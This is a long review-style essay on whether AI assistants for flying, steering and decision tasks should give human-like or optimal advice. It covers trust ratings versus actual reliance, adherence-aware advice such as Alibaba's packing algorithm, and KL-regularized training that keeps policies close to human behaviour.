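About 84% of participants preferred the just-in-time version to the one that was always on. They called the constant ghost plane a "distraction" and "mentally exhausting", and said the just-in-time version gave them "more control". But they crashed about as often and collected about as many waypoints with either version. Mannan considers the prediction about timing supported, although that prediction was about crashes.

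The crash warning may have come too late. If people take about 0.4 seconds to respond, as the simulated pilots in the balancing experiment did, a participant who sees the ghost plane half a second before a crash has about a tenth of a second left to change course. She also has to work out what the ghost plane is doing, which probably takes longer than reading an arrow.

People may prefer just-in-time help because it comes at the right moment, or only because they see less of an annoying ghost plane. Participants' answers on the workload questionnaire were similar when they flew with just-in-time help and when they flew alone. They rated their own performance at 3.27 with just-in-time help and 3.23 without any help, compared with 2.77 when the ghost plane was always on. However, they reported slightly less effort with just-in-time help than when flying alone (p = 0.049).

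Mannan asked which version of the ghost plane people preferred, but not whether they would rather have no ghost plane at all. Showing it at random moments, for the same total time, would test whether the timing matters. Mannan also asked whether the help had come at the right moment, but doesn't report the answers.

People clearly preferred just-in-time help, even though they didn't fly measurably better with it. They didn't fly measurably worse either, so this doesn't show that they gave up performance for the help they preferred. Help that people can tolerate may also have a practical advantage on a long flight, if they would otherwise switch it off.

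### Who benefited and who trusted the AI

The averages may hide differences between participants. Mannan used a clustering algorithm to sort them into four experts, twelve intermediates and ten novices, based on their first unaided flights. These labels describe skill in the simulator, not experience as a pilot. The novices crashed more and spent more time upside down, while the intermediates made sharper turns and reversed the stick more often.

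The arrow helped all three groups collect more waypoints. The ghost plane mainly helped the intermediates, who collected more waypoints, completed more flights and made gentler turns with it. It did little for the novices, perhaps because they couldn't yet carry out the manoeuvres it showed. The experts often flew worse with AI help. They collected fewer waypoints with the ghost plane, flew upside down more and pushed the stick to its limit more often.

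Mannan concludes that the results for intermediate participants give weak and partial support to the prediction about performance. Dividing the participants into groups triples the number of comparisons to 120, and about six of those would look significant by chance.

The evidence that AI help harmed the experts is weaker still. Even if all four changed in the same direction, the test Mannan uses would give a p-value of 0.125, so no result for the experts alone could be statistically significant.

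Mannan also used the same flights to decide who counted as an expert and to set the baseline for the first session. This is a problem because some of the four experts probably had an unusually good five minutes, and would have done worse in the next five with or without the ghost plane. Some novices probably had a bad start and would have improved anyway. Forming the groups from one set of unaided flights and measuring the benefit against another would avoid this.

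The experts nevertheless trusted the AI more than the other groups did, and tended to believe it had improved their flying. The novices thought it made little difference, which was closer to the truth. The intermediates benefited most from the ghost plane but didn't trust it much. Their average rating fell from about 4.0 for the original version to about 3.2 for the retrained one.

Mannan notes that studies in medicine usually find the opposite, with experts more sceptical of AI advice and novices more likely to rely on it too much. Experts in the simulator may have credited the AI for flights that went well because of their own skill. Mannan suggests telling participants how well they flew after each task, which might bring their opinions closer to the results. But there were only four experts, so one person answering 7 instead of 4 would raise the group's average trust by 0.75, more than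 twice the fall in trust that followed retraining.

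## Whether trust ratings predict what people do

The case for human-like assistants rests largely on how people rate them. In the balancing experiment, people gave the human-trained assistants higher trust ratings but followed their advice less often than the other assistants' advice. In the flight simulator, the most skilled participants trusted an aid that may have made them fly worse. If ratings don't predict whether people follow an assistant or leave it switched on, a designer who gives up performance for higher ratings may gain nothing.

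### What a trust rating measures

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that someone or something will help a person reach her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. Researchers often measure it with a single question, as Mannan did in both experiments and the psychologists Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray did in early studies of automated plants. A single question takes seconds to answer, so researchers can repeat it after every trial. But one pilot may take it to mean "Was the arrow accurate?" and another "Would I let the assistant fly the plane?"

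In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) separate three things that researchers call trust: judging a system to be trustworthy, being willing to rely on it, and actually relying on it. They point out that even long questionnaires often mix the first two.

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn and colleagues, 2021) reports that the questionnaire researchers use most is a 12-item checklist by Jian and colleagues (2000). Some items are about trust, such as whether the system is reliable, and others are about distrust, such as whether it is deceptive or likely to cause harm. To get a single score, researchers reverse the distrust answers, so that a 6 on a seven-point scale becomes a 2, and then average all twelve.

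Misreading one question affects a twelve-item score less than a single-item score. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, the answers had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94. This statistic shows how closely people's answers to different items go together, and is rarely much higher. But answers can be consistent without measuring trust, since someone who simply likes an assistant may answer all twelve items favourably. *Trust in automated vehicles*, a review of such measures, therefore treats validity (whether a scale measures what it is supposed to) as the most important test.

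The timing of a rating also matters. *The Difference of Preference versus Performance Can Differ for Concurrent versus Retrospective Ratings* reports that people's confidence during a task predicted their performance better than ratings they gave afterwards. Sauro and Lewis (2009), in *Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics*, found correlations of 0.44 to 0.60 between measures such as errors, time and satisfaction when people rated each task separately. When people gave one satisfaction rating for a whole test, its correlations with the other measures were only 0.16 to 0.24. The trust ratings in the balancing and flight experiments were closer to whole-test ratings, since each covered several minutes of good and bad moments.

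People can also give overly generous ratings. MeasuringU's *Do Users Fail A Task And Still Rate It As Easy?* reports that 14% of users who failed a task still gave it the top score for ease. Everett and colleagues cite evidence that people apply social rules to machines, so some generous ratings may reflect politeness towards the machine, as with the man who told a kitchen robot it had got the job and then chose another.

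Ratings also depend on what people did beforehand. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) describes two studies. In one, people were more confident in their own ability if they did the task by hand before using automation. In the other, trust exceeded self-confidence by a smaller margin when people used the automation first. These results are hard to reconcile, because the extra self-confidence from starting by hand should narrow that margin. But both suggest that an experiment in which everyone starts unaided, as in the balancing and flight studies, may produce different ratings from one in which people start with help.

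### What behaviour can miss

Instead of using questionnaires, researchers can record whether people follow an assistant's advice, override its actions or switch it off, but it is hard to work out why people made those choices.

The main problem with counting how often people follow advice is that their answers can match it by chance. Suppose a person and an AI answer yes-or-no questions separately, and each is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 64% of the questions and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68% even if the person never looks at the AI's answers.

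*Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes a better measure. People decide first, then see the AI's answer, and the researchers count how often they switch when the two disagree. The researchers also ask for a trust rating after each problem and compare that rating with what the person does on the next one, so the rating comes before the behaviour it is supposed to predict. Counting switches is harder with a falling pendulum, because participants have no time to record a first decision.

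A single percentage can also combine two kinds of behaviour with a warning system, responding to an alarm and relaxing because there is none. Patton explains that frequent false alarms make people respond late or not at all, while missed dangers make them less willing to relax when the system is silent. A pilot could therefore ignore most of an assistant's arrows and still depend on it heavily when the screen is blank.

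Overriding is also hard to interpret. A driver may push against the steering guidance because they dislike one turn, even if they are happy with the rest, or may not push because they are too busy. Patton reports that people usually depend more on automation when a task gets harder, though a few studies found the opposite. People doing a hard task may have little choice but to depend on the machine, whatever they think of it.

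Switching an assistant off is the clearest way to reject it, but leaving it on is weak evidence of approval. According to research that Patton cites, people who can choose how much automation to use tend to pick one level and stay with it. An assistant that is on by default may stay on because nobody bothered to change the setting.

### Liking a design and doing well with it

Software designers have argued for decades about a similar gap, between the designs users prefer and the ones they perform best with. Anthony Andre and Christopher Wickens wrote a 1995 article about it called *When Users Want What's Not Best for Them*. In *Measuring usability* (1994), Nielsen and Levy compared users' preferences with their performance in 57 studies. Users generally preferred the design they did better with in about three-quarters of the studies, but in the rest, preference and performance did not favour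 the same design.

Nielsen and Levy had only published summaries, so they could count the studies in which preference and performance agreed but not measure how closely. For *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, Hornbæk and Law (2007) asked the researchers behind 386 studies for their raw data and received usable data for 73. Satisfaction had a correlation of only 0.16 with effectiveness, which includes accuracy, and 0.20 with efficiency, which includes speed. The correlations were a little stronger when people were asked which design they preferred, at 0.24 with making fewer errors and 0.31 with finishing faster.

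These figures are low but still somewhat useful. Users made errors about 13% of the time with the designs they preferred and 18% with the ones they didn't, and they were about 20% faster with the preferred ones. The correlation between satisfaction and effectiveness was positive in 86% of the studies. A designer who knew only which design people preferred would do better to choose that one than to pick at random, but would sometimes choose the worse one.

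Users may prefer the worse design because they can't tell how well they are doing. In six studies that asked people how accurate they had been, their answers correlated with their actual accuracy at 0.22 on average, which was not significantly different from zero. Disoriented people probably find it even harder to judge their own performance. However, Hornbæk and Law left out interfaces for driving and flying, so their figures don't directly cover tasks where a mistake can cause a crash.

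### How closely trust and reliance go together

Patton collected studies that measured people's trust with a questionnaire and also recorded what they did. The average correlation between trust and behaviour was 0.15 (0.13 in a later passage of the dissertation), and individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. The table groups Patton's correlations by type of behaviour, with averages weighted by the number of people. These averages are rough because some people contributed to more than one correlation.

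| Behaviour | Correlations | Range | Weighted average correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing when the automation raises an alert | 10 | −0.22 to 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Agreeing when it raises no alert | 9 | 0.11 to 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Using the automation when it is optional | 6 | −0.23 to 0.71 | 0.04 |
| Looking at the automation to check on it | 3 | −0.41 to −0.25 | −0.27 |

The highest correlation, 0.71, comes from a study of six people by Muir and Moray. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.97, so even this result is compatible with no relationship. The six correlations for optional use are each based on 23 people or fewer, although optional use matters most to a designer who worries that people will switch an assistant off.

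To see what a correlation of 0.15 means in practice, imagine 100 people using the same assistant. Half of them trust it more than the other half, and half of them rely on it more than the other half. If trust and reliance both follow bell curves, the number of people in both upper halves is

100 × (1/4 + arcsin(r) / 2π)

where r is the correlation and the angle is in radians. With no correlation, 25 of the 50 more trusting people would also be among the 50 who rely on the assistant most. With a correlation of 0.15, the number rises to about 27. A designer who used trust ratings to guess which half each person belonged to would be right for about 55 of the 100 people, compared with 50 by tossing a coin.

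The correlation may be weak partly because of poor measurement. Random error in the questionnaire and the record of behaviour would make them agree less than the underlying trust and reliance do. For example, if random error made up 20% of the variation in ratings and 50% of the variation in recorded behaviour, a measured correlation of 0.15 would correspond to a true one of about 0.24, which is still far too weak for one measure to replace the other.

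*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a closer link, with a correlation of 0.425 between people's scores on trust scales and how often they followed an AI's recommendation in an experiment. By the same calculation, about 32 of the 50 more trusting people would be among the 50 who followed it most. The scales asked partly whether people intended to rely on the AI, which is closer to behaviour than a general feeling of trust. The ratings still explained only 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice.

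All these figures come from comparing people, but a designer wants to compare assistants. A low correlation between people doesn't rule out a strong effect of the assistant. If everyone rated assistant B one point higher than assistant A and followed it 10% more often, the ratings would correctly predict which assistant people follow more. This would be true even if the most trusting users of each assistant followed it no more often than the least trusting.

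The experiments that varied automation's reliability are more relevant here. Patton found that trust and use usually rose together as reliability improved. Patton and Wickens (2024, *The relationship of trust and dependence*) add that reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence, so a large improvement in ratings may come with a much smaller change in behaviour. Because these experiments varied how often the machine was right, they don't show that ratings would predict behaviour as well if people trusted one assistant more only because it moved in a more familiar way.

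In some cases, trust ratings clearly don't match behaviour. Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI advisers on moral questions less than human ones, but changed their judgements by similar amounts after hearing from either. They also describe cases where people say they trust a system but don't use it, perhaps because they are anxious about new technology or think the stakes are too high.

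### The same puzzle solver with a button or a timer

In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026) varied only how people received help from an AI assistant. They recruited 66 people online to solve Rush Hour puzzles, in which a player slides cars around a crowded grid to let a red car out. One group had no AI. Another could press a button to ask the AI for a number of moves. The third set a timer before each puzzle, and the AI stepped in if the player did nothing for that long. In both groups with AI, the moves came from a program that always found the shortest solution from the current position.

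Players started each puzzle with $3 and lost one cent for every second and five cents for every move the AI made. Everyone received a bonus equal to the average amount left, so they had a reason not to ask for help they didn't need.

All three groups got about equally far with the puzzles. People with AI help wasted fewer moves, but the timer group finished with significantly less money than the group without AI (p = 0.049). The button group had a similar shortfall, though it was not significant (p = 0.080). The two AI groups used about the same amount of help.

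The timer group rated the help higher, though, giving the AI an average of 5.0 for helpfulness and 4.8 for the quality of its help on seven-point scales, compared with 4.1 and 3.8 in the button group. Luo and colleagues conclude that the way help arrives shapes people's experience separately from the results. Several people in the timer group liked that the AI stepped in when they were stuck, and one compared it to "a gentle nudge".

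The differences in ratings are less certain than that conclusion suggests. Neither was significant in a direct comparison (p = 0.097 and 0.063). They became significant only when the researchers adjusted for how much help people used or how far they got, not when they adjusted for the money left. Having a button or a timer could have affected both help and progress, so adjusting for them may distort the comparison. With 22 people in each group, the study gives a reason to look for such an effect but doesn't establish it.

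The link between use and ratings is clearer. People who used more help rated the AI higher on four of the five scales, including competence and helpfulness. Luo and colleagues suggest a cycle in which apparent success makes people trust the AI more and use it more, despite the cost. But people answered the questionnaire only at the end, so it can't show whether trust or use came first. People who already liked the AI may have asked for more help, or people who had paid for a lot of help may have wanted to believe the money was well spent.

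Some people also failed to recognise good advice. The program always followed a shortest solution, but eight of the 44 people with AI help thought at least some of its moves were useless or random, and one suspected it of making wrong moves on purpose. An optimal strategy can evidently look like incompetence to people who can't see how the moves lead to the solution, and they will then rate the assistant lower even though it is working correctly.

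### Should ratings choose the assistant?

Many researchers argue that people should trust a system as much as its reliability justifies, an idea called *calibrated trust* and usually credited to Lee and See. The corresponding behaviour is to follow the assistant when it is likely to be right and ignore it when it isn't. *Over-reliance* means accepting wrong advice, and *under-reliance* means rejecting correct advice. On this argument, designers shouldn't simply pick the assistant with the highest trust ratings, because people may trust it more than its reliability justifies.

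Suppose a pilot working alone makes the right correction 70% of the time. Her assistant is right 90% of the time in normal conditions but only 50% of the time when a sensor fails, which happens in a fifth of cases. She is right 82% of the time if she always follows the assistant, and 86% of the time if she follows it only when the sensor works.

People sometimes follow an assistant's advice as often as it is right, which is not the same as being calibrated. If the assistant were right 82% of the time and the pilot followed a random 82% of its advice, she would be right only about 80% of the time. She would do better to follow all of it unless she could tell which suggestions were bad.

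People may find it harder to spot bad suggestions from an assistant they like. Raees and Papangelis warn that people may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, without properly assessing its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people with higher trust scores made less use of the underlying evidence in their decisions (a correlation of −0.29). In Patton's review, people who trusted automation more also looked at it less. This saves attention while the assistant is working well, but a pilot, for example, needs to be looking when a sensor fails.

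None of these studies tested whether an assistant that moves like a person causes more over-reliance than one that doesn't. They give a reason to expect it if human-like movement raises trust. Showing people why an assistant might be wrong could reduce the risk. Some participants who saw the AI's sources of uncertainty said they used them to "judge when to trust the system less". Showing these sources could also lower the assistant's ratings while improving people's decisions.

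Defenders of ratings can reply that people get no help from an assistant they switch off. In the example, the pilot loses four percentage points by following the assistant too much and sixteen by switching it off. Over-reliance would then be the smaller problem, unless mistakes during sensor failures are much more serious than others. In that case, a designer could reasonably choose a slightly worse assistant that pilots would keep using.

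But this reply holds only if trust ratings predict who will switch the assistant off, and their correlations with optional use average close to zero. Patton offers a possible explanation. In three experiments, people's use of automation depended on the difference between their trust in it and their confidence in themselves. A pilot who rates her trust in the assistant 5 out of 7 may switch it off if she rates her confidence in herself 6, while one who rates the assistant 3 may keep it on if she rates herself 2. A designer who wants to know which assistant people will keep should ask them about both their trust and their self-confidence, give them an off switch, and count how often they use it.

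Trust can matter even if it doesn't change how much people use an assistant. Patton argues that someone who has to depend on a system she distrusts may feel more stress and check it more often, which takes attention away from her other work. If two pilots follow the same number of arrows, the one who trusts them might have more attention left for other aircraft. So it makes sense to use trust ratings to choose between assistants that work about equally well.

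### After weeks of use

Most of this evidence comes from people who were new to the machine. The average study in Hornbæk and Law's sample lasted about half an hour, and nobody in the balancing or flight experiments used an assistant in more than two sessions. In a study that Patton describes, new customers of an online shop decided whether to use it based on how much they trusted it, while returning customers also considered how useful it was. If people judge assistants the same way, early ratings will give too much weight to first impressions.

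Experience can also change how people use automation. Patton cites studies in which drivers familiar with an automated driving system trusted it more and used it better. In another experiment, people who had trained for seven hours changed the level of automation more often than beginners, partly because switching took less mental effort. So beginners may leave an assistant on or off because they haven't yet learned when it helps.

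These findings don't show whether people would keep trusting a human-like assistant more over time. They might learn how a performance-trained assistant behaves and stop finding it strange, or they might grow tired of arrows that repeatedly conflict with their own choices. The three-week study of robotic arms is the closest to a long trial, but it measured satisfaction rather than trust. The people who steered by hand became much faster with practice, so a comparison on the first day would have exaggerated how much time people lose by keeping control.

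## Whether human-like advice costs performance when people can ignore it

Advice does good only when someone follows it, so an assistant with worse advice can still produce better results if people follow it more often. Suppose a pilot working alone recovers from a dangerous tilt 60% of the time. She recovers 90% of the time when she follows the best possible advice, and 80% of the time when she follows human-like advice. If she follows the best advice on 40% of occasions and the human-like advice on 80%, her overall success rates are

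best advice: 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 60% = 72%

human-like advice: 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 60% = 76%

Following the best advice adds 30 percentage points to her chance of success, while following the human-like advice adds 20. The human-like assistant therefore comes out ahead only if she follows it more than 30/20 = 1.5 times as often. In general, the condition is

f_human / f_best > (p_best − p_alone) / (p_human − p_alone)

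where each f is how often she follows that kind of advice, each p is her chance of success when she follows it, and p_alone is her chance without help.

If she already follows the best advice more than two-thirds of the time, the human-like assistant can't help her as much, because she would have to follow its advice more than 100% of the time. The required ratio falls to 1.2 if she succeeds only 30% of the time without help, and rises to 2 if she succeeds 70% of the time. An assistant that only suggests what she would have done anyway doesn't raise her success rate, however often she follows it, though it may save her time.

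The air traffic controllers in MUFASA accepted their own solutions about 1.3 times as often as those of their colleagues, which would not be enough in this example. In the balancing experiment, participants followed the less trusted assistants more often, so the calculation would favour those assistants even if their advice were no better.

The calculation also assumes that the pilot ignores good and bad suggestions equally often. If she mostly ignores the bad ones, she loses little by following the best assistant only 40% of the time.

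Some experiments with people do support the idea behind the calculation. In *When Suboptimal Rules*, Elmalech, Sarne and colleagues (2015) found in two kinds of decision task that optimal advice did not necessarily improve people's strategies the most. They recommend that the less intuitive the optimum is, the further the advice should be from it. Levy and Sarne (2016) explain in *Intelligent Advice Provisioning for Repeated Interaction* that people seldom accept optimal advice when it seems counterintuitive. They designed two advisers for people who receive advice repeatedly, one to increase users' profit and the other to increase their satisfaction. In tests with hundreds of people, each did what it was designed to do and did no worse than an optimal adviser on the other measure.

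These advisers accommodated people's intuitions but may not have copied their behaviour. *The Impact of Behavioral Similarity on DSS Advice Acceptance* reports a field experiment closer to imitation, in which users accepted a decision aid's advice more when it behaved like them. Higher acceptance alone doesn't show that the users made better decisions.

### Advice for someone who follows only part of it

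In steering or flying, one action leads to the next, and advice that works well if someone follows all of it can be dangerous if she follows only half. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, describe this mathematically. In their model, a person follows each recommendation with probability θ and otherwise acts by habit:

actual policy = θ × advised policy + (1 − θ) × habitual policy

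Designers usually look for the advice that would be best if θ were 1.

One of their examples can be read as a choice between two treatments. A doctor habitually gives a familiar treatment, worth 0.50 to the patient. A new treatment is worth 0.55, but only if she also changes the follow-up care. If she gives the new treatment and then falls back on her usual follow-up, the result is −0.45. An algorithm that expects her to follow everything will recommend the new treatment and the new follow-up. The expected value is then

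0.50 + θ × (θ − 0.95)

If she always follows the advice, the patient gets 0.55. If she follows it 80% of the time, the patient gets 0.38, which is worse than with no advice. The algorithm's plan is an improvement only if she follows more than 95% of its recommendations. Below that, the algorithm should recommend the familiar treatment, even though the new one is better in principle.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any θ between 0 and 1, there are problems in which advice designed for perfect obedience leaves people worse off than following their habits would, by an arbitrarily large amount. If the designer adjusts the advice to θ, however, the expected result is never worse than habit alone, and it never gets worse as θ rises. The usual optimal advice is still the best when θ is close enough to 1, but when θ is close enough to 0, the designer can do no better than recommend what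 the person already does.

The lowest θ at which the usual advice remains best varies a lot. In a simulated maintenance problem where the operator's habit is never to repair the machine, it was 0.88, and below that, the usual advice lost up to 13% of the achievable result. In a simulated choice of drug doses, the threshold was 0.82 for doctors who habitually gave low doses but 0.20 for those who gave high ones, and the largest loss ranged from 6.5% to almost nothing. So a designer needs to know people's habits as well as how often they follow advice. If θ is uncertain, the safest choice is to plan for its lowest plausible value.

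This reason for human-like advice differs from the one in the opening calculation, where worse advice gave better results only because the pilot followed it more often. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cover that case in an extension where θ depends on the action, and they think people may well follow advice more readily when it is close to their habits. If θ is fixed, it doesn't change which advice is best for a single decision. Someone who follows any advice 40% of the time should still get the best advice. But over a series of decisions, advice close to a person's habits can be better even if they follow all advice equally often, because it doesn't lead them into situations they handle badly.

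In the balancing task, an arrow that starts a long push helps only if the participant also follows the arrow that ends it. In the tests with simulated pilots, however, the assistants trained by reinforcement learning prevented the most crashes even though the pilots ignored some of their advice.

An assistant can also withhold advice. In *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, Chen and colleagues (2024) let the machine learn to advise only at critical moments. A person who gets no advice does what she usually does, so in the doctor's case withholding advice would work as well as recommending the familiar treatment.

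### Giving warehouse workers a bigger box

The best field evidence comes from Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, whose packing algorithm tells warehouse workers which box to use and how to fill it. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. Sometimes they knew better. For instance, the algorithm didn't account for items that could be folded or squashed, so workers could fit some orders into smaller boxes. At other times the prescribed arrangement was too difficult or too much trouble, and workers lost time before switching to a larger box.

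The researchers built a new version of the algorithm that predicts when workers are likely to switch to a larger box and prescribes a larger one from the start. They randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. The study covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages over two weeks in 2018, according to a separate summary by Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022).

Workers switched to a larger box for 23.8% of the packages that the new algorithm targeted, compared with 29.5% under the old algorithm. Average packing time for these packages fell by 4.5%. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, reports that the change could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year, because the time saved is worth more than any extra cardboard.

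So the company got a better result from advice that was worse by the old algorithm's standard, which was how well it used the space in the box. But the experiment doesn't show that the gain came from workers following the advice more. A larger box is easier to pack, so the new algorithm may have saved time even when workers would have accepted the smaller one, as many would have. According to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, the new algorithm targeted orders where it predicted a more than 50% chance that workers would overrule the smaller box, but under the old algorithm workers took a larger box for fewer than a third of these orders.

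The new algorithm changed only the instructions it expected workers to reject and left the rest alone, rather than imitating the workers. An assistant for steering or flying could likewise give the best advice by default and switch to something more familiar only where people usually refuse it.

Other field studies show that it matters which advice people reject. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe an experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha in which merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71% of the time and reduced profitability by 5.8%. The overrides raised profits on products whose sales were growing and lowered them on products in decline. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* finds that 90% of judges deciding on bail did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Most of the overrides by that 90% were no better than random. The assumption that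 people reject good and bad advice alike therefore seems about right for most of these judges. But an assistant would gain little by giving way to the best judges, since their overrides already improved on its advice.

A designer can also keep the advice the same and try to change how people respond to it. IESE Business School, summarising research on managers, recommends that software explain its reasons when it departs from an accepted rule of thumb. This may help, but explanations did not make the air traffic controllers in MAHALO more willing to accept advice overall.

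### Training between the two extremes

Designers can also train an assistant to perform well while staying close to human behaviour. A common method chooses the policy π that maximises

average value of its actions − λ × KL(π, π_human)

Here π_human is a policy trained to imitate people. The *KL divergence* measures how far π departs from it:

KL(π, π_human) = sum over actions of π(a) × log[π(a) / π_human(a)]

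It is zero if the two policies are the same and grows as π favours actions that people rarely take. The weight λ sets how much value the assistant gives up to stay human-like.

At the best compromise, moving a little probability from one action to another can't improve the total. This means that Q(a) − λ log[π(a)/π_human(a)] must be the same for every action, where Q(a) is the value of action a. Rearranging gives

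π(a) ∝ π_human(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

The assistant starts from the probabilities with which people choose each action and raises those of the more valuable actions. Suppose people choose an action worth 0 80% of the time and an action worth 1 the other 20%. With λ = 1, the better action gets a weight of 0.2 × e ≈ 0.54 and the other gets 0.8, so the assistant chooses the better action about 40% of the time.

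Some researchers swap the two policies in the penalty and use KL(π_human, π) instead. The table shows how often the assistant would choose the better action under each version.

| λ | Penalty KL(π, π_human) | Penalty KL(π_human, π) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.81 |

The first version gives zero probability to any action that people never take, however good it is. The second allows such an action if it is valuable enough, but it also makes the assistant give some probability to everything people do, including their mistakes.

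The right λ for an adviser would depend on how people respond. A high λ weakens the advice but may make people follow it more, so a designer would have to try several settings and measure how well the person and assistant perform together.

### Results in games and simulated traffic

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, showed that playing well and playing like a human don't always conflict. In chess, they took Maia, a program that imitates human players, and added a search through possible moves that stays close to Maia's choices. The version of Maia trained on the strongest players predicted 53.2% of human moves on its own and up to 54.3% with the search. In Go, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. With some settings, the programs with search also won more than 90% of their games against the same programs without it.

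Adding planning to a program that imitated strong players' moves made it both better at the game and more like those players. Both could improve because strong players plan ahead, and a program that only imitates their moves captures little of that planning.

Jacob and colleagues developed piKL, a method that uses the first penalty in the table, for Diplomacy, a seven-player game of alliances. With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human moves about as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than a search with no penalty and was also more human-like. These results come from comparing the programs' choices with recorded human moves and from games between programs, not from play with people.

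*Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) applied the idea to simulated traffic. The cars learned by driving among copies of themselves, and they received the second kind of penalty when they departed from a policy that imitated 30 minutes of human driving. The researchers then tested one car at a time among recorded human drivers in 10,000 unfamiliar situations.

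| Training | Reached the goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 44.0% | 14.4% | 19.1% |
| Practice with copies only | 67.4% | 27.3% | 7.0% |
| Practice with copies and the human penalty | 76.3% | 14.7% | 9.3% |

The penalty nearly halved collisions, and more cars reached their goals. But cars left the road more often as the penalty grew stronger, because they copied some poor actions from the imitating policy. Some of those actions were probably errors in the recordings, not in the driving. When the researchers replayed the recorded actions exactly, more than 12% of the cars went off the road.

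The follow-up by Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, used far more simulated practice, about 63 years of driving. Without human data, cars caused collisions in 2.1% of situations. Adding 30 minutes of human data cut this to 0.7%, and 30 hours brought no further improvement. A rival system that learned by imitation from 52 days of driving was the most human-like by a standard measure of realism, but it caused collisions in 1.6% of situations.

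Cars trained with the human data drove off the road in 1.4% of situations, compared with 0.6% for cars trained without it, and took about 70% longer to finish their trips. They kept larger gaps and gave way at junctions, while the other cars rushed. The slower trips count as worse performance under the training method, which rewards early arrival, but most passengers would probably accept a few extra seconds for fewer crashes.

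All the driving results came from tests with recorded drivers rather than live ones, so the drivers couldn't make room for the car or be confused by it. Cornelisse and colleagues cite later work in Diplomacy in which agents trained with such a penalty coordinated better with human partners. In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025), people judged how human the agents seemed. In these studies, people were partners, other drivers or onlookers, and the results don't show that people would follow such an agent's advice more often.

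Using human data doesn't guarantee a human-like policy either. Most of Mannan's ghost planes became less like skilled people after retraining. The strength of the penalty matters too. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), policies with a very small penalty weight (λ = 0.01) strayed much further from the imitated human policy than policies with larger weights.

### Mistakes that person and assistant share

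An assistant that makes the same mistakes as its user can't correct them. Suppose a pilot and her assistant are each right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, the assistant is right and the pilot wrong in 16 cases out of 100, and the pilot is right and the assistant wrong in another 16. If the assistant is so similar to her that it shares 14 of her 20 mistakes, each number falls to six.

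Suppose she changes her mind in 60% of the cases where the unlike assistant is right and she is wrong, and in 20% of those where it is wrong and she is right. She gains 9.6 correct decisions per 100 and loses 3.2, a net gain of 6.4. With the similar assistant, she would gain only six even if she accepted every correction and rejected every mistake.

People may still prefer the more human-like assistant. In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) ran experiments with 901 people and decision aids whose errors resembled human errors to different degrees. People thought the aids with more human-like errors were more useful, accurate and predictable. They were also more likely to take advice from these aids when they disagreed with it.

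But an AI that resembles its user disagrees with them less often, so it has fewer chances to change their mind. Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?*, asked people to decide who should receive a kidney, with recommendations from an AI whose values were either like or unlike their own. The AI with unlike values had the larger overall effect on their decisions. Most of these dilemmas had no correct answer, so a larger effect didn't mean better decisions, but a dissimilar AI could also have more influence in a task where one answer is right.

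The compromise with λ partly solves this problem, because the assistant departs further from human behaviour when more is at stake. With λ = 1 and the same human probabilities as before, it chooses the better action 40% of the time if that action is worth 1 more than the other, and 97% of the time if it is worth 5 more.

This works poorly if nearly everyone makes the same mistake. If people choose the better action only once in 1,000 times, the assistant chooses it 13% of the time, even when it is worth 5 more. Disoriented pilots may make this kind of mistake, and an assistant trained on their recordings could learn it. Designers could reduce the risk by recording skilled pilots who can see the horizon, so that the assistant learns how people move when they know which way they are tilting.
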